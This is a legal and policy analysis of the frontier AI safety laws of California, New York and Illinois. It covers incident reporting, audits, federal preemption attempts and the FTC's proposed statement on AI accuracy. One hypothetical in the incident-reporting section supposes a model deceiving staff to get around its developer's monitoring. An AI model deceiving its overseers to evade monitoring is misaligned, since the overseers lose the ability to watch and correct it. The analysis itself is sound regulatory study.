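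Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of the documents it published, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

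Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, and examines its internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these reviews "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is somewhat misleading because a developer with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and get a clean report.

### Reporting one incident in three states

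Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer learns that one of its models has deceived staff to get around the company's monitoring. The deception happened outside any test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The model is in use in all three states.

The developer has a "critical safety incident" in all three states because their laws define the term in the same words. It must report the incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and to California within 15 days, by March 16. If it files in all three states by the Thursday deadline, it complies with each law's time limit.

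A developer still has to file with four offices: California's Office of Emergency Services, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, Illinois's emergency management agency and the Illinois attorney general. The same report should work for all four, since the states ask for the same facts: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report written in three days may contain mistakes, but all three laws let the developer amend it later. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help the states but wouldn't by itself excuse developers from filing in each one.

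Filing to the shorter deadline could still fail in a few situations.

In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In the example, the deadline would be 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

The three states define the start of the reporting period differently. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) mentions both that moment and the moment when the developer determines that one has occurred, so a cautious developer would count from whichever comes first. California counts from "discovering" the incident and does not define the word. Suppose engineers noticed strange logs on February 8 but did not understand them until March 1. A filing on March 4 would probably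 be on time in New York and Illinois, but California could argue that its 15 days had run out on February 23.

New York's act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. California's SB 53 has neither limit. A developer that used a model only inside its California offices might have no obligations under New York's act. It might still have to meet Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline, because that rule isn't expressly limited to models used in Illinois.

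California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. New York's act has no such exemption. If a defense contract forbade a developer to disclose an incident, the developer would be exempt from disclosing it in California but would need another legal argument in New York.

The definition of an incident matters more than any of these exceptions because it excludes a lot. Apart from deception like that in the example, an incident must involve actual harm. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company's network and did $20 million in damage without hurting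 anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it in any of the three states.

### When a federal standard could replace a state one

Each law has an interoperability clause, which lets developers meet some state duties by following a federal standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes a process that is broadly the same in all three states:

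1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to use it files a declaration with the agency.
3. The state then treats the developer as complying with the matching state requirements for as long as it meets the federal ones.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.

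In each state, an agency decides what counts as equivalent: the Office of Emergency Services in California, the office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and, in Illinois, the emergency management agency, which must consult the attorney general. The California and New York laws permit but do not require their agencies to designate a standard, so developers there could not count on a designation even if a suitable standard existed.

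In California and New York, the federal standard would replace only the rules on incident reports. Developers would still have to publish frameworks and model reports and file summaries of internal risks. In New York, they would also have to register and send the state a copy of each federal incident report when they filed it. In Illinois, a federal standard could also replace the framework and audit duties, but only if it required independent audits. The state's registration requirement and whistleblower protections would probably remain.

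A federal standard might qualify in some states but not others. If Congress copied California's 15-day deadline, California could accept it, but New York and Illinois would have good reason to say it is not equivalent to their 72-hour deadline.

For now the clauses save developers no work, since there is no comparable federal standard to designate. Their value in 2026 was mainly legal. Morrison Foerster argues that they make a court less likely to find that a future federal law impliedly preempts the state laws, because a developer could satisfy both governments by following the federal rules. This argument seems right, but it depends on state officials being willing to designate the federal rules. The clauses would also not help against a federal statute that expressly barred state laws.

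In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill whose rules for frontier models closely tracked the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI, a legal research group, noted that the draft included incident reports and a system of independent audits, so it might have met Illinois's test. But the draft would also have suspended state AI laws, so the clauses would have had no effect.

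### What developers did and said

Complying with SB 53 probably took the largest developers little new work. When California's legislature passed it in 2025, it found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. The law made publishing a framework mandatory. Developers can reuse much of that material for other states, and Morrison Foerster advised them to start preparing for Illinois by checking what they had written for California and New York.

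Governor Kathy Hochul announced in September that New York's new registration process for large AI developers would begin in November (Fingerlakes1.com, *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*, 2026). The state opened its online portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what they must provide. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more.

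New York will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Neither the law nor the portal announcement names any company that must file, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

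Outsiders can read a developer's framework and model reports, but they cannot easily tell whether the developer has reported incidents as required. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymized totals, with the first report due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the lack of any publicly known report could mean that no qualifying incident occurred, that developers reported incidents confidentially, or that they failed to report them.

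Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, even though it required audits that the other two states did not.

OpenAI also wanted a federal law. On June 2, 2026, it published a blueprint for one that would copy the main requirements of the three state laws and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism". The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with developers on testing models.

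OpenAI could support both the state laws and federal preemption without contradiction. A company that already follows the three laws would lose little if Congress copied them, and preemption would protect it from a stricter law in a fourth state. OpenAI proposed to keep most of what the states had required, while Trump's executive order sought a "minimally burdensome" policy.

### Do the three laws amount to a national standard?

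The law firm Crowell & Moring called the California, New York and Illinois laws "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed to their common template in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies center, said the states appeared to have coordinated on purpose, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits.

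The details mostly support this view. The three laws cover the same companies and models and require reports of the same events. A developer can write one framework that satisfies New York's wording, report every incident within 72 hours, extend California's whistleblower rules to all its staff and hire an auditor for Illinois. None of this would break another state's law. These laws are easier to combine than the laws on hiring software, which differ even in which tools they cover.

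Critics of state regulation doubt that states should set such a standard. In September 2025, Thierer urged Congress to adopt a national framework promptly, warning of harm to competitiveness, security and small businesses (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The Washington Examiner opinion article *The high price of regulating AI* called regulatory fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". Thierer testified before governors had signed any of the three laws, and the article concerns state AI rules in general. The warning about small businesses applies less here, because the laws exempt companies that don't train frontier models and spare smaller frontier developers most of the work.

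A better objection is that nothing requires the laws to stay similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, described some of New York's provisions as a "marked departure" from California's even after the rewrite. New York's oversight office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, without another vote in the legislature. More states may join, too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Even a law with identical wording could add another regulator to file with and another set of officials interpreting it.

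New York may be the first to diverge sharply. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November on a proposed successor to the RAISE Act that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit developers' computing power. If New York did not license the auditor a developer had hired for Illinois, the developer might have to pay for two audits of the same framework. A limit on computing power would be a bigger change, because a developer could not comply by filing more paperwork. It might have to train a smaller model or keep its work on the larger one out of New York.

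## Could Washington stop a state AI law without Congress?

The executive branch can't repeal a state law, but it can ask a court to strike the law down, or it can make the law expensive for the state to keep. President Trump told federal agencies to do both in Executive Order 14365. By early December 2026, the administration had supported two lawsuits by xAI, proposed a policy statement and made recommendations to Congress. Companies got the clearest relief in Colorado, which agreed to pause a law and soon replaced it.

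### What each instruction produced

The order, as the Federal Register printed it, gave most agencies 90 days, which ran out on March 11, 2026.

| Instruction | Agency | Due | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Justice Department | January 10 | Set up on January 9 |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11 | Unpublished on June 22 |
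| Deny some broadband money to states with listed laws | Commerce Department | March 11 | No notice published by June 22 |
| Review other grants for similar conditions | All agencies | No deadline | No duty to publish results |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on June 22 |
| Explain when federal deception law preempts state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11 | Proposed on July 1, not final on November 29 |
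| Recommend a preemption statute | White House advisers | No deadline | Published on March 20 |

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. Its memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created a task force chaired by the attorney general or a designee. Members come from offices that include the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, which handles the government's Supreme Court cases. The Task Force may argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". That last phrase is broad enough to cover almost any argument, including the department's equal protection claim against Colorado.

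The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law two weeks after xAI filed it. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked enforcement three days later. The legislature then replaced the law before any court decided whether it was valid, though Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that the Task Force "won its first legal challenge" in Colorado.

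Colorado also had its own reasons for replacing the law. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, was among its critics. According to Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, Polis had supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. The Task Force may have sped up a change that was already likely.

Lawsuits are a slow way to overturn more than a hundred new laws a year, since each suit can challenge only one. Jung adds that the department would find it harder to sue without a private plaintiff. It had one in Colorado, and in Minnesota it again backed a suit by xAI. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast still treated as an open question whether the Task Force would get a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

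The Commerce Department had probably still not published its list of onerous laws by November. The list was due on March 11, which some websites misreport as its publication date. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* counted the list among three steps that agencies had neither completed nor announced. The latest explicit report is from June 22, when Jung wrote that the list was still missing. Broadband Breakfast's November review of the year's preemption efforts does not mention one.

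The delay held up other work, because both the broadband conditions and the FCC proceeding depended on the list. It also left companies guessing which laws the administration meant to attack. Trump's order singled out only Colorado's law. A draft leaked in November 2025 had also criticized California's SB 53. After the final version left SB 53 out, Bullock thought it "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain" that the law would become a target. Whichever state laws it named, the list could not have excused a company from obeying them.

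Bullock considered the funding threats the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. A state might drop a valid law to keep its federal broadband money. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program in 2021, and an estimated $21 billion or more of it will not be needed for building networks. Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold that money from states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

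It is uncertain how far the law allows the department to withhold the money. Congress set a formula for dividing it and did not authorize the department to withhold it over unrelated policies. In the order, Trump tried to connect the two by arguing that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects. Bullock found this argument implausible because a transparency rule for AI developers has no obvious effect on laying cable.

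In November 2025 states won a similar case, in which a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. The court found that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. States would have a harder time challenging decisions on broadband funding, because the program's statute exempts those decisions from the usual law on arbitrary agency action and requires courts to uphold them unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that this protection doesn't cover decisions outside the agency's authority.

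The threat was also weaker against California and New York, which have two of the three laws that matter most to frontier developers. Bullock cites an argument by the conservative commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry that these two states can afford to lose the money, while small conservative states need it.

**Other grants.** Trump also told every agency to consider conditions on its discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that state and local governments receive. To qualify, a state with an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. This part of the order could help companies most directly, because a signed agreement would stop the state from penalizing them. But that protection would be temporary, and the order leaves open whether a state could later pursue violations from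 the grant period. Agencies didn't have to publish the results of their reviews, so it is hard to tell how far they got.

**The FCC proceeding.** A federal disclosure standard could have displaced laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but only if the FCC had authority to issue it. The Communications Act gives the commission power over telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the commission's success "highly unlikely". Recent Supreme Court decisions have made such attempts harder. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance.

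The FTC had authority over deceptive business practices, but an FTC policy statement can't ordinarily preempt a state law by itself. A company could cite the statement in court, and the judge would decide whether the agency was right.

The White House also pressured state legislators directly, outside the order. Axios reported that it had intervened in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and described its calls to legislators as "whack-a-mole". Calling friendly legislators before a vote required no legal theory and may have had more effect than the formal program, but it could do little about laws already in force in states run by Democrats.

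### Do state AI laws burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read this as an implied limit on the states. Under this rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted.

The administration's argument is most persuasive for frontier models. A developer trains a model once and offers it nationwide, so a New York rule about managing the model's risks affects a product that Texans also use, though they did not elect New York's legislature. If many states wrote such rules, a company would face combined costs that no single legislature had weighed, and a start-up would have fewer lawyers to handle the rules than a large company.

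*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the main obstacle. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming across the country. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge, holding that effects outside a state do not by themselves make a law invalid. It focused mainly on whether a state had favored its own businesses over outsiders. The leading state AI laws mostly treat local and outside companies alike.

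Supporters of preemption therefore rely on an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, even an evenhanded law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Most of the justices in *Ross* kept this test, so opponents of state AI laws can still use it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used it against the RAISE Act, claiming that the law was unlikely to make anyone much safer.

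Bullock replies that this is a disagreement about policy, which courts usually leave to legislatures. He also points out that the facts in *Pike* were very different. Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, mainly to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit, and the Court noted that the case did not involve a safety law. The RAISE Act is a safety law, and it mostly requires large developers to publish and file documents, most of which they have to prepare for California anyway. A court would probably not find that burden clearly excessive.

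*Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) is a better precedent for the "patchwork" complaint. Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck driving between them would have had to change its mudguards on the way. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law. A developer could make the same argument if two states made incompatible demands of the same AI model. But a company can comply with all the main hiring laws at once, and with all three frontier laws at once.

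Hiring laws are even harder to attack on this ground, because an employer can use different software in each place, or none. A limit on computing power would be much easier to attack, because it could change a developer's product for the whole country. The proposed successor to the RAISE Act could bring such a limit.

Bullock thinks a law that exempted local developers to give them an advantage would probably be unconstitutional. The closest provision in the frontier laws is New York's exemption for academic research at the state's own accredited universities. But few universities can afford to train a frontier model, and a court that objected to the exemption could remove it without striking down the rest of the law.

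### Do existing federal rules already displace them?

To argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, the administration needs an actual federal rule, and there were few about AI.

Lending is a good test of whether state and federal law conflict, because federal law already requires lenders to explain why they turned someone down. Colorado lets lenders add the information it requires to that federal notice, so they can obey both laws. State laws written this way give the Task Force little basis for arguing that they conflict with federal law.

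Frontier developers have a somewhat better argument in New York, because the RAISE Act has no exemption for federal contracts. If a defense contract or the law on classified information barred a developer from reporting an incident to the state, the developer could claim that it was impossible to obey both that restriction and the act. A court that agreed would probably excuse the developer from making that report and leave the rest of the act in force.

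The administration's most ambitious argument would be that the federal government has decided to regulate AI lightly and that state rules obstruct that decision. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal safety regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints. The Court held that an injured driver could not use local law to sue Honda for not installing an airbag, because such a lawsuit would have taken away that choice.

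In *Geier*, though, the regulators had issued a formal safety standard under a statute that authorized them to do so. No agency had done this for AI models. The "minimally burdensome" policy in Trump's order was an instruction to his own officials and did not have the force of law. Bullock therefore doubted that many of the targeted state laws were vulnerable without significant new federal rules.

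He also thought the lack of company lawsuits of this kind against the best-known state laws was a bad sign for the Task Force, since companies with a strong argument would hardly need the government to make it for them. That inference looked weaker in April 2026, when xAI sued Colorado, than it had in December 2025.

### Can a state make a company disclose what it knows?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the amendment by forcing AI companies to disclose or report information. Nearly every law discussed so far requires some disclosure, so if this argument succeeded broadly, it would do more damage to state AI laws than the other two arguments.

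It is unlikely to succeed that broadly. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let states require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A notice that a chatbot is not human fits this description, as does a letter telling a job applicant that software scored her application and which kinds of data it used.

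Frontier laws are more exposed to a First Amendment challenge because they require judgments about catastrophic risk as well as facts, and people disagree about whether such risks are serious. The administration could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a California law requiring social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A federal appeals court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects.

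California could reasonably answer that SB 53 concerns the dangers of a company's own product and lets the company decide what to write in its framework, whereas the social media law concerned a company's opinions of other people's speech. A report that someone was hurt after a developer lost control of a model is a statement of fact. It is harder to predict how a court would treat the risk assessments.

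The First Amendment is more useful for removing parts of a law than for overturning all of it. Even if a developer won on this ground, the court could strike down only the duty to publish risk assessments and leave the incident-reporting requirements and whistleblower protections in force.

### What Congress tried

A federal statute would avoid most of these difficulties, because Congress can expressly preempt state AI laws, attach clear conditions to new grants and give an agency any authority it lacks.

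The 2025 moratorium would have used broadband money as leverage over states too. In its final drafts, a state risked its existing funds only if it accepted part of an additional $500 million. Its sponsors also tried to exempt laws on children's online safety, but the Senate voted the moratorium down 99–1.

The four-page White House framework of March 20, 2026 asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. Trump's exceptions, such as those for child safety and data centers, applied only to the recommendation to Congress, so in principle the Task Force could still sue over a child safety law.

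In Congress, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill in March that would preempt conflicting state laws. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed to make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main source of voluntary best practices. Jung thinks their bill could preempt the states by letting federal agencies take over the whole field. This seems doubtful, because states could still impose requirements if the federal practices were only voluntary.

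By June the administration had become more interested in AI safety. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the White House issued an order on AI security shortly before Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act.

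The draft Great American AI Act, which Roll Call reported on June 4, would have barred state rules "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years after enactment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) agreed that it could preempt all three. Bullock called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much. Anthropic wanted any preemption read narrowly, with doubts resolved in favor of the states.

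The two representatives then narrowed the preemption in a new bill, which had three sponsors from each party when it was introduced on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan said that preemption now covered only the catastrophic risks the bill regulated, and that this change won over Public Knowledge. But News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs.

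### Which duties the bills would have left standing

Neither bill would have given deployers much relief from state AI laws. The June draft exempted from preemption laws of general application and laws on "post-deployment activities", including the distribution, offering and use of AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits of that risk, and incident reports.

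| State duty | Would it survive the June draft? | Would it survive the FRONTIER Act as introduced? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks and risk reports | No | Probably not |
| Frontier incident reports | No | Probably not |
| Illinois's outside safety audits | No | Probably not |
| New York's registration of large developers | Probably not | Probably not |
| Whistleblower protection at frontier developers | Unclear | Probably |
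| California's training-data summaries (AB 2013) | No | Probably |
| Documents that Colorado requires vendors to give deployers | Unclear | Yes |
| Notices, explanations and human review | Yes | Yes |
| New York City's hiring bias audits | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot disclosures | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act column is uncertain because the bill does not define the word "new." It could mean duties that a state adds after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive, or it could mean any duty beyond the federal ones. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules, which suggests that existing laws would be preempted too.

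The bill would also give frontier developers new federal duties, some stricter than the states'. Its definition of a critical safety incident, for example, includes the theft of a model's weights even if nobody gets hurt. It would also cover some companies that the states largely exempt. A developer with $80 million in revenue over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time.

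Preemption under this bill would not free developers from regulation. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, ten times the maximum fine for a first violation of any of the three state laws.

The bill gives large developers up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, but its bar on state rules has no delayed start. Read literally, the bill would block state framework duties before the federal ones began, which might briefly leave developers with neither.

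### After the midterms

Democrats won the House in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that they are set to hold both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, though a federal standard is possible.

On November 19, Representative Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor. The act would override state laws that protect people less than it does, but leave more protective ones in force. Its rules would also apply in states with no such law.

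A federal floor would be difficult to apply because neither New York's law nor California's is more protective on every point. New York's deadline for incident reports is shorter, but California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's doesn't. If officials compared the laws one provision at a time, a developer might have to follow New York's deadline, California's whistleblower rules and the federal rules on everything else, which is close to what it would do without a federal act.

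President Trump could veto any such bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, sees a chance for compromise on a light federal law. A stalemate, which would leave the state laws in place, seems at least as likely. House Democrats have little reason to pass the broad preemption Trump wants, and he has little reason to sign a bill that preserves the stricter state laws he has spent a year attacking.

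Timing was also a problem for companies that waited. Colorado's replacement law, the RAISE Act, most of Illinois's frontier law and California's rules on automated decisions all apply from January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress begins its term.

A company that ignores a state law in the hope of preemption benefits only if three conditions hold. A court ruling or federal statute must come before the state penalizes the company, it must cover the particular duty the company ignored, and it must not replace that duty with a similar federal one. If the company gives each condition an even chance and assumes they are independent, it should put the chance of all three at one in eight.

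A retailer that uses hiring software has a well below even chance of being freed from a state AI law. Both Obernolte-Trahan bills would have left its duties in place, so it would need a court to strike down the state law, and hiring laws are among the hardest to attack under the Commerce Clause. A frontier developer had more reason to hope for preemption but would have gained less from it, because it would still have needed a safety framework under the FRONTIER Act, and the June draft's bar on state rules would have expired after three years.

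## Could obeying a state AI law break federal law?

Obeying a state AI law probably doesn't break federal law if the company is open about what it did. The concern comes from the FTC, which enforces the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that Trump had ordered in December. In it, the FTC argues that an AI company may be deceiving people if it steers a model's output away from what they expect without telling them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

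The administration's lawsuits and funding threats targeted states, but under this theory the federal government could pursue a company for how it complied with a state's law. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its example, saying it "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

### How the FTC reaches that conclusion

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company claimed or omitted something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and that was material, meaning it mattered to the consumer's choices. The commission has used this test since the 1980s, but applying it to the aims that developers train into their models is new.

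The FTC starts with AI companies' advertising, quoting Anthropic's description of its Claude models as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The commission concludes from language like this that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to produce the best output they can with their technology and resources.

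Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls much of this puffery, meaning vague boasts that customers don't take literally. Sayyed directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021. He points out that when a promise isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the commission's own test requires evidence, such as a survey, that people understood it that way. He seems right that a few slogans can't bind a whole industry. But a vendor that advertises "the most accurate candidate ranking available" has made a much more specific promise.

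The FTC next argues that consumers expect output free of undisclosed aims. Its main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices". Most people would probably call that deceptive.

Ordinary cases are harder because every developer trains its models to balance several aims, and the FTC concedes that consumers often expect this. It acknowledges in a footnote that the exact line may be difficult to draw. But it excludes hallucinations (false statements caused by a model's technical limits), refusals to produce legally unprotected content, and limits that developers impose for cybersecurity.

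As evidence that people trust AI, the commission cites a Forbes column reporting that over 90% of users don't check its answers. Sayyed replies that this may show people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about how developers trained the model.

The FTC presumes that hidden aims are material, meaning that consumers care about them. Under its 1983 guidance, the commission can presume this for express claims and for claims about central features such as performance or safety, but should be careful with other implied claims. It should also look closely before acting against cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate, since dishonest sellers already lose out to competitors. Sayyed thinks many chatbots fit that description. Hiring software mostly doesn't, because an applicant can't try out a rival product, so the FTC would have an easier time acting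 against it.

The commission then argues that a company's motive is irrelevant, so obeying a state law is no excuse for deceiving people. Sayyed agrees, and there is precedent. In *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court let the commission act against a retailer's conduct even assuming that Illinois law allowed it.

But Illinois had not required that conduct. If a state did require a company to deceive its customers, the company couldn't obey both governments, and federal law would prevail. The FTC is right on this point in the last step of its argument, where it claims that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commission concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law.

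But the FTC also accepts that a company can avoid deception by disclosing what its model is designed to do. This removes the conflict, as Sayyed points out, because a company can adjust its model as the state requires and disclose the adjustment to satisfy the FTC.

As a fallback, the FTC could argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct Section 5 by pressuring developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). Sayyed answers that the burden of disclosure does not create a conflict. He has the better argument, at least for hiring tools, because a vendor that changed a model on purpose should be able to explain the change.

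### Why the statement didn't bind anyone

Even a final policy statement would not create new duties, because it only announces how an agency intends to use powers it already has. To penalize a company, the FTC would still have to prove a violation of Section 5, and a judge could reject the agency's interpretation of that section. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a note by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and calls it curious that the FTC asked for public comments on one.

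Issuing a binding rule on deceptive practices takes the FTC much more work. Congress requires the agency to give advance notice and hold informal hearings, and it allows courts to review the rule. Companies that break such a rule can also face civil penalties, which the FTC ordinarily can't obtain for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

The FTC may have opened the comment period partly to strengthen the statement's claims about preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave little weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its rules preempted state lawsuits, partly because the agency had announced that view without first asking for comments. The FTC did ask for comments first, but it still hadn't followed the procedure for a binding rule.

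A proposed statement carries even less weight, because the agency may still revise or drop it. The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal and gives no effective date. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have issued a final or revised version or brought an enforcement action based on it.

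Companies still had some reason to take the theory seriously. Section 5 is already in force, so the FTC could bring such a case without finalizing anything. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that the commission had made a very similar argument in February, when it warned Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users. That was only a warning, though, and the FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned specific claims about what a product could do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

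### An adjusted hiring tool in Colorado

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applicants. In tests, 50% of men and 35% of women pass, largely because gaps in work history lower an applicant's score. The vendor gives those gaps less weight for everyone, and 48% of men and 43% of women then pass. It still advertises "the most accurate candidate ranking available" on its website. An employer in Denver buys the tool in February 2027, and neither company tells applicants about the adjustment.

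The strength of an FTC case would depend on whether the adjustment made the scores less accurate. If gaps in work history don't predict how well people do the job, the old model was underrating many women and the new one is more accurate, so the website's promise is no less true than before. But if gaps do predict performance slightly, and the adjustment reduces the share of correct predictions from, say, 80% to 78%, the vendor has given up some accuracy to narrow the difference between men's and women's scores while still advertising the most accurate ranking available.

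The employer is the most likely victim of that deception, since it read the website and paid for the tool. Applicants may never have seen the advertising. The FTC might still count them as victims, because Arnold & Porter read the proposal as also requiring disclosures to people on whom a company uses an AI system, such as employees. But it would be harder to show that applicants were misled, since few have any expectation about how a vendor weighs gaps in work history.

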